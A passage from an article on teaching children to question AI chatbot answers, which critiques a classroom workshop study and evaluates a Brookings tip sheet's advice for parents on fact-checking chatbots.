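| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability, and two days is too short to show a lasting habit. The workshop did not cover checking facts in outside sources. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Practice seems to help pupils question incomplete answers, but there is little evidence yet that it helps them catch answers that are complete and plausible but false.

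Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge of AI did not predict how carefully they used the chatbot. A parent or teacher will learn more by watching a child use a chatbot than by asking whether the child knows it can be wrong.

### Advice for parents

*Helping kids question what AI tells them*, a tip sheet from the American research institute Brookings, suggests that parents and children aged 10 to 14 ask a chatbot a factual question together, then find a credible source that confirms the answer. This is sound advice because it gives the child a source outside the chatbot and an adult to help judge it. The suggested questions include how photosynthesis works and how to find the area of a trapezoid. Chatbots rarely get these wrong, so a child who checks only such questions may conclude that checking is pointless. Parents could also include an answer they know to be false, ideally on a subject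 the child knows well.

The sheet also advises children to check at least three other reliable sources before using information from AI. At two minutes per source, checking ten facts for a homework assignment would take an hour, and few children will keep doing that. One textbook written for the course is usually enough for settled school subjects. Three sources make more sense for a disputed claim or a news story, if they didn't copy from each other.

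Another suggestion is to discuss what to do if two chatbots disagree. This is useful as long as the child also learns that two chatbots can agree and both be wrong. According to the sheet, about a third of one OpenAI model's answers to questions about people contained false information. That figure comes from a single test reported in 2025, so it isn't a reliable guide to current models or ordinary homework.

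The sheet doesn't advise children to try a question themselves before asking the chatbot. For mathematics, that advice may be the most practical addition, since it requires no extra reading and lets a parent see what the child already understands.
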